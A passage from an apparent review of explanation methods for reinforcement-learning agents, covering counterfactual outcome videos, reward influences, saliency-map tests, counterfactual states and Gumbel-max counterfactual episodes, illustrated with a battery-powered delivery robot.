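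Ninety people tried the new explanations in three StarCraft scenarios. In a rescue task, they answered 80% of the questions correctly with distal explanations, 71% with the earlier causal ones and 62% with none. The difference between distal and causal explanations was not significant in that task or in one with an opponent. It was large only when people had to help the agent build something, with 81% correct for distal explanations and 50% for causal ones. In that scenario, people said what they would do next themselves, and it is useful for a partner to know what the agent is preparing for.

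The researchers still drew the arrows by hand. They say that such graphs are easy to check against data, but that drawing them may become infeasible in larger domains. They propose learning the graph during training through causal discovery, which tries to infer causal arrows from data. The learned graph would have to represent the environment correctly, and the program would still need something like the decision tree to connect the graph to the agent's choices.

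### Showing both outcomes on screen

An action can be explained by where it leads without using a causal graph. Saulières counts 16 works that use expected future states and 10 that use expected rewards. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) takes a simple approach with a program called COViz, which shows people a video of what follows the chosen action and what would follow the rejected one.

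At every step of a simulated run, COViz saves the state, makes the agent take its second-best action, and then lets it follow its usual policy. It records the next seven states, returns to the saved state, and continues with the action the agent preferred. In a driving simulator, COViz shows the alternative as a red rectangle that starts in the same place as the agent's car and then moves away from it.

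A long run produces far too many pairs to watch, so the program ranks them by

|V(s_fact) − V(s_foil)|

where s_fact and s_foil are the last states of the two recordings and V is the total reward the agent expects from a state onwards. A large difference means that the alternative would have left the agent much better or worse off.

The researchers tested COViz with three driving agents that earned different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. People watched four scenes for each agent and judged which of two rewards it cared about more. The table gives the fraction of correct answers:

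| What people saw | First study (115 people) | Second study (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| scenes only | 0.31 | not tested |
| COViz | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| reward decomposition | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| both together | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The combination did significantly better than any of the others. It helped most with an agent whose second preference, the right-hand lane, was hard to tell apart from its first, changing lanes. People in the second study always saw the combination last, so practice may have helped, but the first study didn't have this problem and gave almost the same result. The scores for the single explanations are hard to interpret. Amitai and colleagues call them better than random, but somebody guessing between two rewards should be right half the time.

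The combination helped people most, but in the second study 26 of the 49 participants ranked it last, and 28 ranked COViz first. This is a reason for caution about studies that measured only preferences, such as van der Waa and colleagues' pilot.

COViz forces only one action, so the agent can often undo it on the next step, much as planners sometimes undo an action that a user has inserted. This made the two videos almost identical when the researchers picked scenes by the gap between action values. Chance is also a problem again, because a recording of the delivery robot setting off at level 3 would show a successful trip seven times out of ten.

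The researchers acknowledge that COViz doesn't explicitly answer the "why" question. It shows outcomes, and viewers have to infer the agent's preferences. Reward decomposition shows those preferences, which is probably why the two worked so well together.

### Tracing the influence of each reward

Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, combine simulated futures with separate types of reward, without changing how the agent itself learns. They train extra models, called influence predictors, on the agent's experience. Each one learns how strongly a single source of reward, such as a goal or a flight of stairs, affects each state and action:

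U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′)

The vertical bars turn penalties into positive numbers, because U_c measures how strong an influence is, whether good or bad. When a user asks why the agent didn't take another action, the program simulates both paths and averages each influence along each. It then puts the difference into words, for example "If I go up, I fear falling down the stairs; going down feels safer".

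The formula has the same weakness that Juozapaitis and colleagues found in the Hybrid Reward Architecture. Each predictor takes the maximum over its own next actions, so the stairs predictor estimates what would happen if the agent headed for the stairs. It therefore measures how exposed the agent is to a danger, not how likely the agent is to run into it.

The researchers checked how often the predictors' combined choice of action matched the agent's. In a simple grid world, it matched 72% of the time, or 76% when a trained classifier combined the predictors. Agreement rose to 83% in states where at least one influence was fairly strong, and above 90% where influences were stronger. The explanations are therefore most trustworthy near goals and dangers, where people are also most likely to need them.

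In a study with 81 people, participants predicted whether an agent would go up or down on its way to a goal. Some coloured shapes were dangerous, but nobody told them which. The first round was rigged so that everyone guessed wrong and then saw an explanation. These are the shares who got both of the next two rounds right:

| Explanation | Both predictions right | Found the explanation useful |
|---|---|---|
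| influences | 86% | 81% |
| average action values of both paths | 67% | 48% |
| map of the agent's values | 63% | 32% |
| none | 55% | not applicable |

Only the difference between influences and no explanation was statistically significant. The second row is a direct test of explaining a choice with two numbers. For example, people were told that the average was 9.84 for going up and 9.66 for going down, and 38% of them found this useless.

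The comparison wasn't entirely even. The influence explanations named the dangerous shapes, as in "the dangerous blue obstacles", which was what people needed to know for the next round. Simply stating that blue is dangerous, without any contrast, might have worked as well. The phrase "I fear" is also questionable, because it suggests a feeling where there is only a higher average. Alabdulkarim and colleagues can reasonably reply that people found these explanations easier to understand than the numbers.

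### Which parts of the picture favoured the action

None of these methods shows what a camera-guided agent was responding to. Researchers often use saliency maps for this, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a decision. Many programs make these maps by blurring or covering one part of the image at a time and recording how the agent's preferences change. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2025) argues that this misses the joint effect of several parts, so the agent may not choose the same action when shown only the highlighted areas.

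The paper's own method, VisionMask, is a neural network that learns to produce a map for each action the agent could take. Its training uses two contrasts. If the agent sees only the areas highlighted for the chosen action, it should still choose that action, while the areas highlighted for a different action should make that choice less likely. If the agent sees only what the map leaves out, it should have as little preference as possible between its actions. Training does not change the agent.

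The researchers compared VisionMask with five other methods in six environments. They report that its maps were more faithful, meaning that the highlighted areas better reproduced the agent's choice, and that the maps changed little when the image changed slightly. They also report that the maps helped people understand the agent's decisions and judge how far to trust it.

VisionMask tests its maps on the agent itself, so it gives more direct evidence of what drove a choice than simulating the outcomes does. But a mostly hidden image may be unlike anything the agent saw in training, so the agent's reaction may not reveal much about its normal behaviour. A map also shows where the relevant information is, but not how the agent used it. If the delivery robot watched its battery display through a camera, a map might highlight the display when the robot charged at level 3. The user would learn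 that the display mattered, but not that the robot would still have charged at level 5 and would have delivered at level 6.

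## Counterfactual states from 2017: what would have to differ for the agent to act otherwise

A counterfactual state is an altered version of the agent's situation in which it would choose a different action. For example, the delivery robot might have the same parcel but a battery at level 6. Saliency maps do not show such states. To find one, a program changes the agent's input and runs the agent again. When the robot with the timer charges at nine, such a program would not wrongly attribute this to the battery, because that robot would charge then at any battery level.

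### The smallest change that alters the output

The idea of counterfactual states comes from work on classifiers. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed a way to explain automated decisions to the people affected without describing the program's internal workings. In its example, a bank's program refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000, and the explanation is that it would have granted the loan if the applicant had earned £45,000. The applicant can then check whether the bank has the right income, contest the decision, or try again after a pay rise.

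Under their definition, a counterfactual explanation says that the program gave its output because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have given a different output if those variables had had other values and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally the change is as small as possible. To find it, a program looks for the altered input x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

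Here x is the actual input, x′ is the altered input, f(x′) is the output for x′, and y′ is the output the user asked about. The first term measures how far f(x′) is from y′, and the second measures how far x′ is from x. The program repeats the search with larger values of λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

For the robot at level 3, let the output be 1 if it delivers at once and 0 if it charges, and let the distance be the number of battery levels changed:

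| Altered level | Choice | First term | Distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | charge | λ | 0 | λ |
| 4 | charge | λ | 1 | λ + 1 |
| 5 | charge | λ | 2 | λ + 2 |
| 6 | deliver | 0 | 3 | 3 |

If λ is 1, the total is lowest at level 3, so the search leaves the battery level unchanged. If λ is above 3, the total is lowest at level 6, and the explanation is that the robot would have delivered immediately if its battery had been at level 6.

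With several variables, the answer depends on how the program measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of variable k, a measure of how much it usually varies. Dividing by it makes a change count for less in a variable that varies a lot. Adding up plain differences, rather than their squares, tends to confine the change to a few variables.

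They tried this on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and admission test score. For each student, they asked what would have produced an average prediction. With plain squared distances, one student with a grade average of 2.7 and a test score of 18.3 would have needed a grade average of 8.4, which no student comes near, and a test score of 20.6. With the weighted distance, only the student's test score had to change, to 34.9.

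For the two black students in their table, the explanation also changed the student's race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. The explanations for the white students did not change race, but as Wachter and colleagues point out, that doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because a counterfactual reveals only some of the things a decision depends on.

### "Even if the battery had been at level 5"

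A semifactual names a change that would not have altered the outcome. For example, even if the battery had been at level 5, the robot would still have charged. Someone told only that the robot would have delivered at level 6 might otherwise assume that it would also have delivered at level 5. Together, the two statements show that the robot switches from charging to delivering between levels 5 and 6.

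The numbers behind the robot's choice give a more exact switching point. If p is the chance of running dry, delivering at once is worth

10(1 − p) − 20p = 10 − 30p

Charging first is worth 8, so delivering at once is better when 30p is less than 2, that is, when p is below 1/15 (about 0.067). At level 5, p is 0.1, which is too high, but at level 6 it is 0.02, which is low enough.

"Had the battery been at level 6" describes the policy the robot has now, while "Had the chance of a breakdown been below 1/15" describes what a well-trained robot would do. If somebody opened a shortcut that cut the risk at level 5 to 0.05, this robot would keep charging at level 5 until new trips had corrected its estimates.

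Gajcin, Jeromela and Dusparic (2024) developed what they describe as the first programs to generate semifactuals for reinforcement-learning agents, in *Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*. One searches for states that the agent could reach through future actions, and the other for states it would have reached if it had acted differently in the past. Both favour semifactuals close to the point where the outcome might change, because these are more informative. For the robot, a listener learns more from "even if the battery had been at level 5" than from "even if it had been at level 4".

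In the study, 90 people saw semifactuals for an agent that hunts a dragon on a small grid, then predicted its next action in new situations. Those who saw explanations from a method designed for classifiers were right 69% of the time, compared with 75% and 78% for the two new programs, but the differences were not statistically significant. Every group saw semifactuals, so the study can't show whether they work better than no explanation.

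Semifactuals may also persuade people too easily. Gajcin and colleagues cite research by Rachel McCloy and Ruth Byrne, who found that "even if" statements make an outcome seem more correct and harder to change. The explanation "it would have charged even at level 5" leaves out that the robot's choice at that level was close, 8 against 7.

### Testing saliency maps by changing the game

Altering the state can also test explanations from other methods. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) did this for saliency maps in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. They first reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that were based on such maps, only three of which came with any further experimental evidence.

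They then tested three claims of their own, which they had formed by watching agents play Atari games with saliency maps displayed. They used a version of the games that lets an experimenter edit the game state, such as the position of a brick, and then draws the new screen. The game itself produces these screens, unlike the blurred or covered images used to make most saliency maps.

The first claim concerned *Breakout*, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. A tunnel through the wall lets the ball reach the top rows. The maps strongly highlighted the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the highlighting should have followed the tunnel when Atrey and colleagues moved it. But it weakened when they shifted the bricks left and strengthened when they shifted them right, so its strength depended on the tunnel's position.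 They measured the highlighting, not where the agent sent the ball, so the agent may still aim at some tunnels, but the maps aren't good evidence that it does.

In *Amidar*, a game similar to *Pac-Man*, the maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways, such as showing random numbers or counting down from 3,000. The agent did worse by varying amounts, often because it died early, but the highlighting stayed nearly the same. So the score influenced the agent, but the map did not show how much.

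The third claim was that the agent watches for nearby enemies, because enemies seemed to become highlighted as they approached. Across 1,000 frames, the correlations between distance and highlighting were weak, with some positive and others negative. Moving the enemies closer or further away barely changed the highlighting.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but do not explain behaviour by themselves. They tested three older types of map, so their results don't automatically apply to VisionMask. However, anyone who can edit an agent's surroundings could test VisionMask's maps in the same way.

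### Drawing a screen on which the agent acts differently

An experimenter who edits a game has to decide what to change, but for agents that see only pixels, other researchers have trained neural networks to generate the counterfactual state. The first attempt, *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2019), led to a longer paper with user studies, *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021). The later paper defines a counterfactual state as one that differs minimally from the actual state s but leads the agent to choose action a′ instead of a.

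The agent's own network turns a screen into an internal summary, z, and then turns z into a probability for each action, π(z). The method adds three networks:

1. An encoder, E, compresses the screen into a short code, E(s).
2. A discriminator tries to predict the agent's action probabilities from this code. The encoder learns to prevent this, so the code loses whatever information the agent uses to choose.
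3. A generator, G, learns to redraw the screen from the code and the action probabilities together. Its error is the squared difference between G(E(s), π(z)) and s. The code no longer contains what matters to the choice, so the generator has to get this from the probabilities.

To create a counterfactual state, the program keeps the original screen's code and gives the generator different action probabilities. Invented probabilities might not match any real screen, so another network searches the agent's internal summaries for a realistic summary under which the agent favours a′. In one *Space Invaders* example, the agent moves left and shoots, but on the generated screen, which has one fewer enemy, it moves right.

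Olson and colleagues ran two studies with people who were not experts in machine learning. The first tested whether participants could tell generated screens from real ones. In the second, participants identified a flawed agent more effectively with counterfactual states than with similar screens from the real game or with no explanation. Olson and colleagues conclude from these results that the generated screens were realistic enough to be useful.

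In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), including Olson, describe identifying the flawed agent as a fairly easy test. That agent could not see one type of object in the game, so viewers only had to notice that this object never changed in the counterfactual states while other objects did. They didn't need to understand what the agent was trying to do.

Huber and colleagues also found a weakness in the training. Nothing in the generator's error directly requires the agent to choose a′ when it sees the new screen, and in their tests it often failed to. Their own method treats each action as a category of screens, namely those on which the agent takes that action. Moving a screen from one category to another is then like turning a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra while leaving the field unchanged, which existing image generators could already do. The generator takes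 a screen and a desired action, and its training combines three aims:

- The new screen should look real. A discriminator learns to tell generated screens from real ones, and the generator learns to fool it.
- The new screen should lead to the desired action. The discriminator also learns to predict the agent's actions, and the generator's error grows if it does not predict a′.
- Only what matters should change. If the generator converts the new screen back to the original action, the result should match the original. This part of the error is ‖s − G(G(s, a′), a)‖₁, the sum of the differences between pixels.

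The researchers collected training screens by letting the agent play but making it act at random a fifth of the time, so that it reached more varied situations. They left out the screens with random actions, removed duplicates and balanced the number of screens for each action.

The discriminator only imitates the agent, so a generated screen could pass the discriminator without changing the agent's action. Anyone using the method should run the agent on each generated screen to check. Huber and colleagues measured how often the agent's action changed, and report that their method did better than the earlier one on several such measures.

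They illustrate the method with a *Pac-Man* agent that does not take the shortest route to a pill. The agent may have failed to recognise the route, or it may be avoiding a ghost. In the counterfactual state, the ghost is gone and the agent takes the short route, which supports the second explanation.

Huber and colleagues trained three *Pac-Man* agents on different rewards for their user study. One learned from the game's usual points, which are highest for eating blue ghosts. Another earned rewards only for power pills, and the third for each step it stayed alive. Participants used the explanations to work out each agent's strategy and to choose an agent for surviving or for scoring points. They worked out strategies best with the new method. Huber and colleagues call this the first evidence that counterfactual explanations can help people work out an agent's strategy, but they add that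 the study exposed deficiencies in such explanations.

### Explanation or adversarial example?

The smallest change that alters an output may be invisible to people. Researchers have known since 2014 that tiny changes to an image can make a neural network classify it as something completely different, and they call such images adversarial examples. Wachter and colleagues acknowledged that their counterfactuals are computed in essentially the same way. In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) show formally that both methods look for the x′ that minimises the distance d(x, x′) from the original input x while producing the output y′. Browne and Swift ask why the result explains a refused loan but makes an image classifier look broken.

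Wachter and colleagues had suggested two differences between counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples. One was that work on adversarial examples uses the wrong measure of distance, which favors small changes to many pixels over changes to a few variables. Browne and Swift answer that researchers have fooled networks by changing a single pixel, which is a sparse and visible change but still explains nothing.

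The other suggestion was that adversarial images are not possible worlds, because they lie just outside the space of real images. Browne and Swift reply that some still fool a network when printed and photographed, so they can occur in the world, especially if someone puts them there deliberately.

They answer that the variables differ in meaning. "If your income had been higher" makes sense to a loan applicant because income is a concept people use and could be a reason to lend, while one pixel's brightness is neither. This seems right, and it helps explain why the missing ghost works as an explanation. The generator changes pixels, but viewers see a change in an object they can name.

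An adversarial example still shows something true about the agent. Suppose the delivery robot reads its battery display through a camera, and altering five pixels would make it deliver at level 3. Anyone responsible for the robot would want to know this. A generator that has learned to draw only realistic displays would instead produce one showing level 6, at which the robot delivers. That explanation is more useful to a customer, but it leaves out the smaller five-pixel change because the generator can't draw it. Requiring realistic states makes the explanation easier to understand but hides how fragile the agent is.

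### Near in features, far in actions

The methods so far measure how different two states look. Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this measure does not carry over directly from classifiers to agents. A classifier makes a single prediction, but an agent moves from state to state, and chance may affect where it ends up. Two states can have similar features but be far apart in terms of execution, according to Gajcin (2023) in *Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. If the delivery robot is in one of two parallel corridors, a position just through the wall is only half a metre away, but the robot might have to drive 50 metres to get there.

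Gajcin and Dusparic also point out that an agent's decisions depend on its goals as well as its current state. At level 5, the robot charges because of the penalty for a breakdown. That penalty shaped the policy during training but is not part of the state, so a search through states will never find it.

Their program RACCER looks for counterfactual states by trying out sequences of actions. Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, describe its three measures:

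- Reachability is the number of actions between the actual state and the counterfactual one. Fewer is better.
- Fidelity measures how likely the agent's policy would be to take those actions.
- Stochastic uncertainty measures how far chance could prevent the sequence from producing the desired result.

The original RACCER searches a tree of possible action sequences, scores them by a combination of the three measures, and keeps only states in which the agent would choose the action the user asked about. RACCER-Advance also searches forward from the current state, but replaces the tree with an evolutionary algorithm that repeatedly varies the most promising sequences. RACCER-Rewind starts several steps in the past and searches for earlier actions that would have led to a different decision now. It still outputs a state, unlike programs that describe what would follow a different action.

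The work on semifactuals gives the formula for fidelity, in which lower scores are better:

F = 1 − Π exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′))

The fraction is the probability of an action in Baker and colleagues' inverse planning model with β = 1, and Π multiplies these probabilities over the whole sequence. At level 3 the probability of charging is about 0.999, so charging scores 0.001. If charging always fills the battery to level 6, RACCER-Advance has an ideal answer, because the counterfactual state is one action away, the robot is almost certain to take that action, and the action's outcome is certain.

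The answer that the robot will deliver once it has charged may reassure somebody waiting for the parcel, but it explains little about why the robot didn't leave immediately. RACCER-Rewind could give a more helpful answer, for example that the robot would have delivered at once if it had charged after its previous trip.

The fidelity score also depends on the scale of the rewards. At level 5 the probability of charging is 0.73. If the designer multiplied every reward by ten, the robot would make the same choices, but the probability would rise above 0.9999. Long sequences also score badly, even if the agent prefers every action in them. Ten actions with a probability of 0.73 each have a combined probability of about 0.04.

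A counterfactual state has to be reachable if the explanation is meant as advice. A loan applicant needs a change they can make, and Gajcin argues that suggestions that are hard to follow, or do not work, waste people's time and reduce their trust. But a state that no action could have produced may still help someone who only wants to understand a past decision. "If the corridor had been empty" can explain a robot's detour even if the robot cannot clear corridors.

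### Four methods on a bike-sharing system

According to Saulières, counterfactual explanations are still under-represented in reinforcement learning research. Most tests have used games or small grids. Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic built EARL, a software library that contains GANterfactual-RL and the three versions of RACCER. They compared these methods on a simulation modelled on New York's bike-sharing scheme.

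The agent moves up to ten bikes at a time between five stations. It sees 38 features, including the weather, the type of day and the number of bikes at each station. It loses 100 points for each bike that a station is short and 0.01 for each bike it moves. The researchers chose 100 situations in which the best action was much better than the worst, and asked each method for a state in which the agent would act differently:

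| | GANterfactual-RL | RACCER | RACCER-Advance | RACCER-Rewind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situations with an explanation (coverage) | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Training needed first | about 16 hours | none | none | none |
| Time per explanation | under 0.001 s | 191 s | 35 s | 71 s |
| Features changed (sparsity) | 69% | 31% | 57% | 59% |
| Plausible states | 82% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A state counted as plausible if it obeyed three rules, one of which was that a station can't hold more bikes than it has room for. RACCER finds its states by running the simulation, so it was bound to do well on this measure. GANterfactual-RL generates new states from patterns in its training data, and almost a fifth of them broke at least one rule. The researchers had adapted GANterfactual-RL to work on lists of numbers instead of images, so this result doesn't measure how often the original image version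 generates impossible game screens.

A developer who wants thousands of explanations may accept 16 hours of training, but half a minute is a long wait for someone who has just seen the system do something odd. RACCER also needs a simulation that a program can reset to any chosen state, a feature the researchers had to add to theirs.

None of the methods came close to a minimal change. Even the original RACCER altered about 12 of the 38 features on average, and GANterfactual-RL altered about 26. People usually mention one or two causes, so someone would still have to work out which of the 12 differences mattered. One reason may be that much else changes while the agent acts, as customers take and return bikes.

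The high coverage is also less impressive because the test was lenient. The agent has so many possible actions that the researchers accepted any change of action. A state in which it moved six bikes instead of seven would count. The test therefore doesn't measure how well the methods work for questions about a particular foil, such as why the agent sent bikes to the third station rather than the fourth.

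The comparison did not report reachability, fidelity or stochastic uncertainty, although RACCER was designed around them. It also involved no users, so it did not test whether seeing these states helps people understand the agent better or whether people prefer the nearest counterfactual. Gajcin and colleagues name the lack of a user study as a limitation.

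## Counterfactual episodes from 2019: what would have happened after another action

An operator overrules the delivery robot and sends it out at battery level 3, and the battery runs out on the way. The chance of that was 0.3 at level 3 and would have been 0.2 at level 4. Would the battery still have run out if the robot had left at level 4?

A program that starts a fresh simulation at level 4, much as van der Waa and colleagues' program simulates a rejected action, would return 0.2. That is correct for trips in general, but the operator is asking about this trip, on which something went badly. Perhaps the corridor was crowded and the robot had to keep stopping. A counterfactual episode is what would have happened that same morning with the same crowd but a fuller battery. Everything before the change stays as it was, as on Lewis's reading of counterfactuals, and the chance events of the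 actual episode carry over.

Courts ask counterfactual questions in medical malpractice cases, where a claimant has to show that the injury would not have happened "but for" the doctor's mistake. Oberst and Sontag (2019) give this example in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*.

### Pearl's three steps

Judea Pearl's method for answering such questions needs a structural causal model, in which variables from outside the model stand for chance. Researchers call these variables noise. The method has three steps:

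1. Abduction: use what happened to infer which values the noise probably had.
2. Action: set the action or condition to its imagined value.
3. Prediction: run the altered model with the noise from the first step.

Pearl's "abduction" is narrower than Peirce's because it produces no new hypotheses and only revises the probabilities of noise values already in the model. If a thief had drained the battery but the model did not include thieves, this step could not identify a thief as the cause.

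Suppose a single random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, represents how easy the trip is. The robot runs dry at level 3 if the number is below 0.3, and at level 4 if it is below 0.2. The robot ran dry at level 3, so the number was between 0 and 0.3. Two thirds of that range lies below 0.2, so the chance that the robot would also have run dry at level 4 is 2/3.

### Why more trips would not settle it

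Suppose instead that each battery level has its own independent random number. The breakdown at level 3 then gives no information about the number for level 4, so the answer is 0.2, as in a fresh simulation.

Both models predict three breakdowns in ten trips at level 3 and two in ten at level 4. The operator could not tell the models apart even after logging a million trips, because each trip leaves at only one level. The counterfactual is therefore not identifiable from the data.

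The choice of model can determine whether the operator is blamed. Leaving at level 4 would have prevented this breakdown with probability 1/3 under the model with one shared number, and 0.8 under the model with independent numbers. A manager who blames the operator only if this probability is above 1/2 would therefore blame the operator under the independent model but not under the shared one.

Knowledge of the building helps in a way that trip counts do not. If crowds drain the battery, the same crowd would have been there at level 4, which supports using the shared number. It would also help if the operator logged how crowded the corridor was, because crowding would then be part of the robot's state and less of the outcome would depend on chance.

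### The Gumbel-max model

When there are only two outcomes, the standard assumption of monotonicity is enough to determine the answer. Under this assumption, a change that makes breakdowns less likely overall never causes one on a trip that would otherwise have succeeded. The independent numbers violate this, since a fifth of the trips that succeed at level 3 would have failed at level 4. With monotonicity, the answer for the robot is 2/3.

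Most agents can end up in more than two states. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four possible outcomes, of which outcome 2 happened:

| Outcome | Probability under the action taken | Probability under the other action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 (happened) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The outcomes can be laid end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each as long as its probability, with a random number picking a point on the line. If the order is 1, 2, 3, 4, the point was between 0.25 and 0.5, and that stretch belongs to outcome 3 under the other action. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, the same stretch belongs to outcome 4. The data fit both orders equally well, but outcome 3 is a strange answer because the other action makes it less likely and leaves outcome 2 exactly as likely as before.

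Oberst and Sontag rule out such answers with a condition they call counterfactual stability. If outcome i happened, the result could have been j instead only if the other action multiplies the probability of j by a larger factor than it does the probability of i. The factor is 1 for outcome 2, about 0.83 for outcome 3 and 2.5 for outcome 4, so the result could have changed from 2 to 4 but not to 3. When there are only two outcomes, this condition implies monotonicity.

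Their Gumbel-max model meets the condition. It picks the next state by

next state = the j with the highest value of log P(j | s, a) + gⱼ

P(j | s, a) is the probability of reaching state j after action a in state s. Each possible next state has its own noise, gⱼ = −log(−log uⱼ), where uⱼ is a uniform random number between 0 and 1. The next state is the one with the largest value of log P(j | s, a) + gⱼ. This rule selects each state j with probability P(j | s, a), so researchers can add it to any model with a finite list of states. To find a counterfactual, a program can draw many sets of noise and discard those that would not have produced what actually happened. It then applies the rule to the remaining sets, using the probabilities for the other action.

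The assumption gives a definite answer to every such question, but no evidence that the answer is right. Oberst and Sontag say that data alone cannot distinguish their model from others that fit.

The method was tested on simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A program learned a new policy from the records of 1,000 patients treated under a good policy, but it couldn't see their glucose levels or whether they had diabetes. Standard estimates rated the new policy above the old one, although it was much worse. The counterfactual estimates were similarly optimistic on average, but they included a prediction for each patient. About 10% of the patients had died but, according to the model, would probably have lived under the new policy.

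One of these patients had dangerously low glucose when the new policy would have stopped all treatment. The model predicted a quick discharge because it had learned that patients usually go home if treatment stops while their other three vital signs are normal. The counterfactual was useful because a doctor reading it beside the patient's chart could see that it was wrong.

### Changing at most k actions

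When a long episode ends badly, people may not know which action to ask about. Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, search for the best alternative sequence of actions that differs from the actual one in at most k actions. They use the Gumbel-max model to calculate the probability of each next state given what happened at that step, then work backwards from the end of the episode.

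Let h(s, r, c) be the highest total reward the agent could expect over the last r steps, starting from state s with c changes left. It is the larger of two quantities:

- Keep the actual action a: R(s, a) + Σ P̃(s′ | s, a) h(s′, r − 1, c)
- Switch to the best other action b: R(s, b) + Σ P̃(s′ | s, b) h(s′, r − 1, c − 1)

R is the immediate reward, and the sums run over all possible next states s′. Switching to a different action uses up one change, and once none are left, the program has to keep the actual actions. This technique, dynamic programming, solves each small problem once and reuses the result, so the program doesn't list every possible sequence of actions.

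One real episode can have many explanations, because the altered episode can unfold in several ways and the best changes may differ between them. In artificial tests with a lot of randomness, the number of explanations grew rapidly with k, so Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest keeping k low.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also applied the method to records of 73 people who each had 10 to 20 weekly sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy for depression. The state was one of five levels of severity, and the action was the theme the therapist chose for the session. With up to three changes of theme, the expected improvement was modest for most patients and above 3% for a fifth. It could not have been negative, because the method can repeat the actual sequence. They infer that most therapists' choices were almost optimal in retrospect, but five levels of severity may also be too crude to tell good choices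 from bad ones.

For one patient, the expected improvement was 9.5%. The method mostly replaced sessions on changing patterns of thought with sessions on becoming more active, especially around the time the patient started to get worse. A psychologist who had worked on the original trial found this sensible, because work on thoughts is very hard when symptoms are severe. Her comment suggests that therapists may choose themes partly by how a patient is coping. If the severity score misses some of that, the model's estimate of a theme's effect will include effects of the patient's condition. Tsirtsis and colleagues did not show the explanations to the therapists who had made the decisions, but they propose such a study as future work.

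### A range instead of a number

A program can also report the lowest and highest answers that any compatible causal model gives, instead of choosing one model. For the robot at level 4, these are 0 and 2/3. The answer is 0 if every trip that fails at level 4 would have succeeded at level 3. It cannot exceed 2/3, because breakdowns are two thirds as common at level 4 as at level 3.

Calculating exact ranges used to mean solving an optimisation problem that grew exponentially with the number of states and actions. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that simple formulas give the same result. They narrow the range with stability and a further assumption, which has two parts:

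- What actually happened cannot be less likely in the counterfactual than in a fresh simulation.
- Something that could have happened but didn't cannot be more likely than in a fresh simulation.

The range for the robot then runs from 0.2, with the independent numbers, to 2/3, with the shared number. Stability does not narrow the range to 2/3 here because Lally and colleagues apply it only to the outcome that occurred, the breakdown. Oberst and Sontag's condition also covers what would have followed if the trip had succeeded.

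The Gumbel-max model can violate the second part of the new assumption. In a small example, the agent could have reached a certain state but didn't, and the model raised that state's probability from 0.6 to 0.65.

Lally and colleagues used the ranges to find policies with the best guaranteed result across all compatible models. In all five of their test environments, these policies had better worst-case results than policies based on the Gumbel-max model. This comparison favours their method, because worst-case results are what it maximises. On one sepsis episode, the Gumbel-max policy did better on average.

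The choice of model matters more when the environment is more random. The average range was 0.08 wide in a fairly predictable grid and 0.55 in a more random one. In the more random grid, the cautious policy often repeated the agent's actual actions because no change was guaranteed to help. Users may be disappointed to hear that no change would reliably have helped, but a more definite answer would rest on an assumption that nobody can check.

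These ranges assume that the transition probabilities are known. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) also allows for errors in estimating them from data. Its method searches for the fewest changes that would have achieved a target reward on average, even in the worst case. In one grid episode that ended in a fire, one change avoided the fire on most counterfactual paths, but two were needed to reach the goal on more than 60% of them. The Gumbel-max model often underestimated the number of changes needed. However, the probabilities in the main tests were estimated from 100,000 simulated episodes, and records of 73 patients would leave far wider ranges.

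All of these methods need a finite list of states and actions, which doesn't suit quantities such as speed. Lally and colleagues mention other work that uses bijective causal models, in which every value of the noise leads to a different result, so the noise can be calculated exactly from the actual result. Suppose a robot is expected to cross a building in 60 seconds but takes 70. If the model adds the noise to the expected time, the noise was 10 seconds, and the robot would have taken 60 seconds at a higher speed with an expected time of 50. Here too, the answer depends on the assumption that the delay would have been the same at the higher speed.

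### Ranking causes in traffic

A self-driving car's actions depend on the vehicles around it, and a causal model of a whole junction would be hard to write and quickly out of date. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents CEMA, a program that instead needs only a simulator that can generate plausible futures for all the vehicles. To explain an action, CEMA goes back to a moment before it and simulates 100 alternative courses of events, in only some of which the car takes the same action.

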